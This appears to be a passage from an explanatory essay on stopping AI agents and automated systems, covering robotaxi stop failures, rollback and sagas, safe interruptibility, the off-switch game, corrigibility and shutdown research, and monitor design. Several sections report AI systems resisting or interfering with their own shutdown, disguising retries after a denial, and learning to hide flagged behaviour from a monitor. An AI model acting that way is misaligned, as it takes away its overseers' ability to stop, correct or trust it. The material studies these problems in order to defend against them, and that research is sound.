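The second stop came from a monitor that used no information about pedestrians. Cruise ranked malfunctions in five "degraded states" by how well the car could still drive, and the wheel mismatch put the car into one that required a stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitor is an example of a layer that helps because it uses different information, although it acted four seconds too late to prevent the dragging.

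Pulling over was meant to achieve a *minimal risk condition*, the robotaxi industry's term for a safe state. Koopman objects to the name because it means only a stable, stopped condition, which does not guarantee minimal risk. He argues that after probably hitting a person, the car should at least have waited for remote staff to approve any movement. It waited about a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone to intervene.

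The cost rule for thresholds supports waiting. Suppose blocking a lane for a minute costs $50, and moving the car with a person underneath costs $5 million. The car should wait whenever the chance that somebody is there exceeds about 1 in 100,000. After a collision with an object the software can't identify, the chance is surely much higher. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have led the designers to favor moving the car.

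Cruise also kept the rest of its fleet on the road after the crash, which its chief executive called an "extremely rare event". California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meetings with officials, but that nobody pointed it out to the regulators. Cruise relied on a video to show it, and poor internet connections interrupted the video. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software, which suggests that the other cars could have responded to a similar collision the same way.

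### The Waymo cars that waited for help

Waiting for a person can also fail when many machines do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

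*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's figures, which show that the company's 829 cars in the affected area stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to collect it. The county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a later city hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that probably confuses the number of stoppages with the number of cars.

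Long stoppages were a small share of the total but still did harm. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo also blamed the hotline delays on the surge in requests from its cars. That surge evidently both kept cars stuck and made it hard for dispatchers to reach the staff who could have moved them.

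Such a system can jam quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote staff and each request takes one minute, so staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute and staff can keep up. If each car instead asks after every 20 minutes of driving, which is three times as often, staff can keep only 400 cars moving, and the other 400 stand still waiting for help.

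Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. The threshold for requesting confirmation had worked with a small fleet but produced too many requests with a large one. Philip Koopman, who had analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

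Stopping can be a safe state for a car on its own, but not for hundreds of cars in the same traffic jam. Waymo paused its service at 5:55 pm, but this did not clear the streets straight away, and San Francisco received the most reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 pm. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

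Waymo has since changed its system so it can tell the whole fleet about a power cut. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's director of product management as saying that the cars then don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals. This removes the requests instead of adding staff to answer them, but it also removes a human check at thousands of unusual junctions, so safety depends on how well the cars handle them alone. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has per car.

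The two cases call for different rules about waiting. Collisions are rare and mostly unrelated, so every car that has hit something can wait for a person. Dark traffic signals affect the whole fleet at once, so the cars need a way to proceed without help. A company with many coding agents should make the same distinction. If an outage of the automatic classifier sends every agent's request to the same few employees, most of the agents will stop, and some may leave work half-finished.

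### Half-finished work

In the migration of the customer table, the right response to a stop depends on how far the agent has got.

| Last step completed | Condition after a stop | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Copying some of the rows | The website still uses the old table | Delete the partial copy |
| Pointing the website at the new table | New orders go only to the new table | Copy the new orders back, then switch the website |
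| Deleting the old table | Only the new table remains | Restore the old one from a backup |
| Emailing customers about the change | Customers have read the message | Send a correction |

Databases have long solved part of this problem. Before each change, the database writes the old value to an *undo log*. If it has to stop, it works backwards through the log and restores each value. It treats the group of changes as a *transaction*, which takes effect either completely or not at all.

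The undo log works like a backup controller, so it too has a takeover threshold. Suppose the log has room for 2 million changed rows, the agent changes 50,000 rows a second, and a stop order takes five seconds to work. The agent will change another 250,000 rows in those five seconds, so the order must come by the time it has changed 1.75 million. If the order comes later, the database may not be able to restore everything.

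An undo log can reverse only changes inside its own database. To offset a payment or an email, the company needs a new action, called a *compensating action*, such as a refund or a correction. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem described the *saga*, a long job made of separate steps, each with a compensating action that the system can run if a later step fails. Compensation is often incomplete. A refund doesn't cancel an overdraft fee that the original charge caused, and people who read the first email still know what it said after they get a correction.

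### Transactions for agents

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as a transaction, which takes effect only if the result meets the task's conditions and preserves certain required properties. Otherwise the system undoes the intermediate steps or compensates for them.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Developers can always roll back the agent's knowledge by cutting its context short, but whether they can undo its changes depends on the actions it took. Rolling back only the knowledge is dangerous because an agent whose context goes back to step 5 doesn't know that it paid a supplier at step 7, so it may pay again.

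*POLAR* describes how two earlier systems handle recovery. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS records each action on a stack, and a separate undo agent reverses the actions if a measure of severity gets worse. *POLAR* objects that people can audit such a rollback only after it has run. This is a serious problem if a model wrote the recovery steps, because a model that confused two databases when planning the deletion could confuse them again when planning the repair. Tested recovery code would be better for the customer table.

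*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether and how they can be undone. It holds some effects in a buffer and never releases them if it cancels the transaction. It lets reversible changes to outside systems go ahead, and compensates for them where possible if it cancels. It holds back irreversible actions until it accepts the whole transaction. In tests with deliberate faults, Atomix recovered cleanly more often and kept irreversible actions from being released too early, provided it had classified them correctly. If a developer labels "send email" as reversible, for example, the email is sent before the transaction is accepted.

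Atomix also deals with agents that work at the same time. Suppose one agent changes a price from $10 to $12, and a second agent sends an invoice for $12. Restoring the price to $10 leaves the invoice wrong. The system must track which effects belong together and check that earlier conflicting work has finished before it treats any of them as final.

Undoing changes can be very fast when they are all on one computer. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. The trials replayed fixed sequences of actions without a language model and measured changes to files, so they don't show how long it would take to reverse a payment. Rejecting risky transactions also cut average task time from 25.55 to 23.64 seconds, but only because the rejected tasks ended before the agent had completed all their steps.

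*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability and that even fewer systems could undo outside effects. Most of the systems don't record which decisions and actions followed from a particular memory, so if a memory turns out to be false, staff have no list of what to repair.

### Irreversible steps last

Designers can reduce the need for compensation by moving irreversible steps later in a job. Suppose a job has ten steps, one of them irreversible, and each step has an independent 2% chance of triggering a stop. If the irreversible step comes third, the chance of a stop during the seven steps after it is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. If it comes last, that chance is zero. In the migration, the agent should copy every row, compare the two tables and run the website on the new one for a while before anyone deletes the old one.

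Putting the irreversible step last doesn't work for every job. Two irreversible steps can't both come last, and sometimes later steps need the result of an irreversible one, such as a delivery number from a supplier who has already accepted the order. Making the step reversible for a time may then help. A company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or rename an old customer table and delete it a month later. The renamed table takes up storage and keeps personal data for longer, which may break a promise to delete it.

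## Systems that adapt to being stopped

A stop can also change how a system behaves afterwards. If developers sometimes interrupt an agent while training it by trial and error, the interruptions affect the rewards it collects. The agent may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. The operator wants it to carry boxes. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it receives no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside.

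### Learning as if no stop will come again

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't change what it finally learns. More exactly, after any history of interruptions,

value of the best uninterrupted behaviour − value of the learned behaviour → 0 as training continues

The stop has to replace the robot's own action, for example by making it power down. If a person instead picked up the robot while it was trying to carry a box, the robot would learn that carrying boxes fails half the time.

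Even then, the result depends on the learning method. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard methods that estimate the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has just stepped outside, which earns nothing in itself. Carrying a box is worth 10, powering down is worth 0, and staying inside would have been worth 6.

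| Method | Target without a stop | Target with a stop | Average if half the trips end in a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sarsa | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

The Q-learning robot keeps going outside because its target ignores the forced action, but the Sarsa robot stays inside because it values going outside at 4.5 and staying inside at 6. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change to Sarsa. When someone interrupts the robot, the modified version uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the stop imposed.

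The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if stop orders always work in some situations. The agent must therefore ignore some stop orders, though fewer and fewer over time. Under one permitted schedule, it obeys an order at step t with probability 1 − 1/ln(t), so after a million steps it still ignores about 7% of orders. Under other schedules, it ignores fewer orders but explores more slowly. Ignoring stop orders in this way would be unacceptable for an emergency stop on a customer database, so a company would need to do this training in an isolated copy.

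The result also assumes that the reward is correct, but people often need to stop a system because its reward is wrong. A safely interruptible agent plans as if nobody will ever stop it again, so the possibility of a stop gives it no reason to leave irreversible steps until last, and designers have to impose that order themselves. Orseau and Armstrong left open how to make an agent prepare for a scheduled interruption.

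They also left open whether every learning method can have the property, including methods that adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers mostly train language-model agents with methods of that kind. A gate also works differently, because it returns a refusal that the agent can read instead of replacing the agent's command with another one. If training includes such refusals, the agent can learn which commands the gate blocks.

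### When one agent is stopped and another learns

Agents can also learn from each other's interruptions. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to use them when snow makes the road dangerous.

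El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this problem can arise even when each agent uses Q-learning. In their simplest case, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent currently favours 1 but picks at random in 20% of rounds, so it picks 0 in 10% of all rounds. If staff force it to pick 1 in 90% of all rounds, it picks 0 in only 1%. The first agent doesn't see the stops, so it learns that choosing 0 earns, on average, a tenth of what it would earn without them.

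One remedy is for each agent to learn the value of combinations of actions, but that takes a lot of computation when there are many agents. The other is to tell every agent whenever one is stopped, and to leave those steps out of the training data. A company using the second remedy to train several coding agents together would record each stop in every agent's log.

Deleting interrupted steps from the training data can also bias what a system learns. Suppose a car skids on one icy bend in ten, and the driver takes over only after a skid has begun. If the developers delete every step with an interruption, the remaining data contain no skids, and the car learns that ice is safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that the chance of an interruption depends only on the situation and the action, but real operators often react to outcomes. The proof also covers only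 agents that store their estimates in a table, not neural networks.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility removes the effect of past stops on learning. A different approach is to give the agent an incentive to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot designed to satisfy its human overseer's preferences without knowing for certain what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the overseer decide.

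Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its overseer with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A perfect overseer would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to the overseer is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore gains 6 on average by leaving its off switch alone and deferring, compared with acting at once.

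If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then

value of deferring = 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

This falls below 1 when e exceeds 6/13, or about 46%. An overseer only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore worth asking, though that depends on how unsure the robot is.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
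|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Allowing bad actions and refusing good ones also matter separately. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If an action has a 70% chance of being good, deferring to someone with that refusal rate would still be worthwhile, provided they wrongly refused less than about 12% of good actions.

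Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has the right goal and the toddler has poor judgment. But by the same reasoning, a robot that is wrongly certain of its goal would deny an off switch to a competent adult.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible about the goal, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot loses more of its usefulness this way when it has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes the overseer is the robot's only source of information about the goal. With other sources, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, learning more, and then deciding for itself.

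### When the agent's goal contains a mistake

The main objection to the off-switch game is that it works only if the robot is unsure about the right things. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already described an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. The agent would want to learn which drugs satisfy people most, but would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them.

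*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage one programming error can do. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The robot has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says, so 5% of games end in a loss of 50. Even if every other game scored the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

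Adding a stop instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from following it. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the human can ask for the safe action and stop any robot that ignores the request, which raises the average to 0.9. But the average becomes negative again if the robot can take a route on which the stop doesn't work.

Carey concludes that a stop should depend on one small, verified part rather than on all of the agent's goals being correct. For the customer table, this favours giving the agent a credential that staff can revoke over training it to respect requests to stop.

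### Paying an agent for being stopped

Another idea is to set rewards so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a stop. If the agent earns 10 for finishing a job and 4 for being stopped, it has a reason to prevent the stop. If it earns 15 for being stopped, it has a reason to cause the stop, perhaps by doing something harmful so that people stop it.

*Utility indifference*, a method that Soares and colleagues examine, adjusts the reward to make the two cases equal:

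reward if stopped = shutdown score + expected task score if not stopped − expected shutdown score if stopped

If the expected task score is 10, the agent now expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. It will shut down when someone presses it, and it won't give up any of its score to make a press more or less likely. But this creates two new problems.

First, the agent may have no reason to make its helpers stoppable. Suppose the coding agent starts a background copying job, and making that job stoppable would take one second. If the job can't be stopped, the shutdown score might fall from 1 to −1,000. But the formula subtracts the expected shutdown score, which cancels the loss, so the agent has no reason to spend the second.

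The second problem is what Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the stop button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected task score if not stopped is then 10, and the agent receives that amount whether or not it is stopped. It therefore builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely.

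*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down. Developers would keep the off button out of its reach, so the agent would press it only if it had escaped their control, and its shutdown would act as a tripwire. Such an agent would have a reason to manipulate people into stopping it, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

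*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent will prevent a stop if it expects to do better by running, and will cause one if it expects to do worse by running.

To get round this, Thornley (2025) proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. It may prefer a good five-hour run to a bad one, but it has no preference between a five-hour run and a ten-hour run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length is when it chooses what to do.

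Suppose an agent is equally likely to be stopped after five hours, having produced work worth 10, or to run for ten hours and produce work worth 20. Spending effort to prevent the stop would cut these values to 9 and 19 but raise the chance of the longer run to 90%. An ordinary agent compares averages and prevents the stop, because 18 is more than 15. Thornley's agent compares runs of the same length, 9 with 10 and 19 with 20, and doesn't prevent the stop because doing so gives less in both cases.

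Researchers train this by reducing the reward for a run length each time the agent chooses it again. In a simplified version with a 10% reduction, four long runs earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while two long and two short runs earn 3.8. An agent that can't recall its earlier choices does best by choosing between the lengths at random.

The proposal already has some practical relevance, because some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests since 2025, including one cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026). In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, an early test of the proposal, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to move around small grids. The agents learned to pursue their goals well at each run length and to choose randomly between lengths.

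*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger agents and language models. According to its original abstract, training cut the average probability that a model would pay to influence its shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These lower probabilities would still be too high for a stop that has to work.

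Those figures are also in doubt. In an October 2026 update to their summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the researchers acknowledged that the order of the answer options had partly driven some of the language-model results. A model that tends to pick the first option can seem to have or lack a preference for reasons unrelated to shutdown. The researchers reran the experiments on four models with the options in random order, and report that the trained models still chose at random between lengths and worked effectively in unfamiliar settings. But these models are small, and the experiments don't show how a leading agent would behave on a long job.

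### China's stock-market circuit breaker

A stop can also change people's behaviour before it happens, if they expect it. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts all share trading after a large price move. A 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, and regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

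Economists call the way a nearby trading limit draws the price toward it the *magnet effect*. A shareholder who might have waited until tomorrow to sell has to sell now if trading may stop in ten minutes. These sales push the price closer to the limit, which gives other shareholders the same reason to sell.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, volatility rises sharply as the price nears the limit, which makes a halt more likely. Suppose the index is 1 percentage point above the limit, and its remaining movement that day has a standard deviation of 1 point. If prices move at random, the chance of a halt is about 32%. If the nearby limit doubles the volatility, the chance rises to about 62%.

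The effect is harder to measure in real markets, because prices usually get near a limit because of bad news, which raises volatility anyway. Chen and colleagues report that their data support the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, on one measure, the pull of individual shares' price ceilings grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide limit, though this result comes from only a small group of shares.

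AI agents could produce something similar if they share a budget. Suppose 40 agents share a limit of 500 customer records a day, and each can see how many are left. An agent that waits may find none left, so it has a reason to read records early, including some it may not need. The budget then runs out sooner than it would if the agents couldn't see how much was left. A gate on single actions doesn't create this race, because one agent's command doesn't use up another's allowance.

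*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing a halt on volatility instead of a fixed price, which reduces the magnet effect in its model. The company could similarly respond when agents read unusually fast, or require approval for each further batch as the total grows, so that agents gain less by reading early.

### A monitor that training never uses

Penalising a model for behaviour that a monitor flags can teach the model to hide that behaviour. If the number of flags falls after training, it is hard to tell whether the model has stopped the behaviour or is hiding it, unless the company has a second monitor that was not used in the training.

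Suppose 100 of every 10,000 training runs contain a violation. Monitor A, whose flags lower the reward, catches 90 of them. Monitor B, which has no effect on the reward, catches 80.

| | Before training | After, if violations became rare | After, if they became harder for A to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from A | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Flags from B | 80 | 4 | 75 |

Monitor A gives the same result in both cases, and only monitor B distinguishes them. This works as long as B doesn't miss the same things as A and the company doesn't use B's results to select models. If the company trains 20 versions and keeps the one B flags least, B has become part of the training too.

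Keeping B separate means training may reinforce a violation that only B catches. The company can address this by correcting the task or the reward that made the violation advantageous.

### Thresholds an agent can't count on

An agent can also adapt within one session, for example by retrying after a denial or, as OpenAI's long-running model did, by disguising its next attempt. A denial should therefore identify the rule the action broke, so that the agent can find a permitted way to do the job, but it shouldn't reveal the score or threshold.

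Keeping the threshold secret may not be enough, since an agent that is denied thousands of times in training could learn roughly where it is. The company could set each session's limit on customer records at random between 300 and 500, so that an agent can't safely plan to stop at 499. But a harmless session that needs 350 records would then reach its limit a quarter of the time, while a fixed limit of 500 would never stop it. Random limits are therefore better suited to a brief pause for approval than to a full stop.
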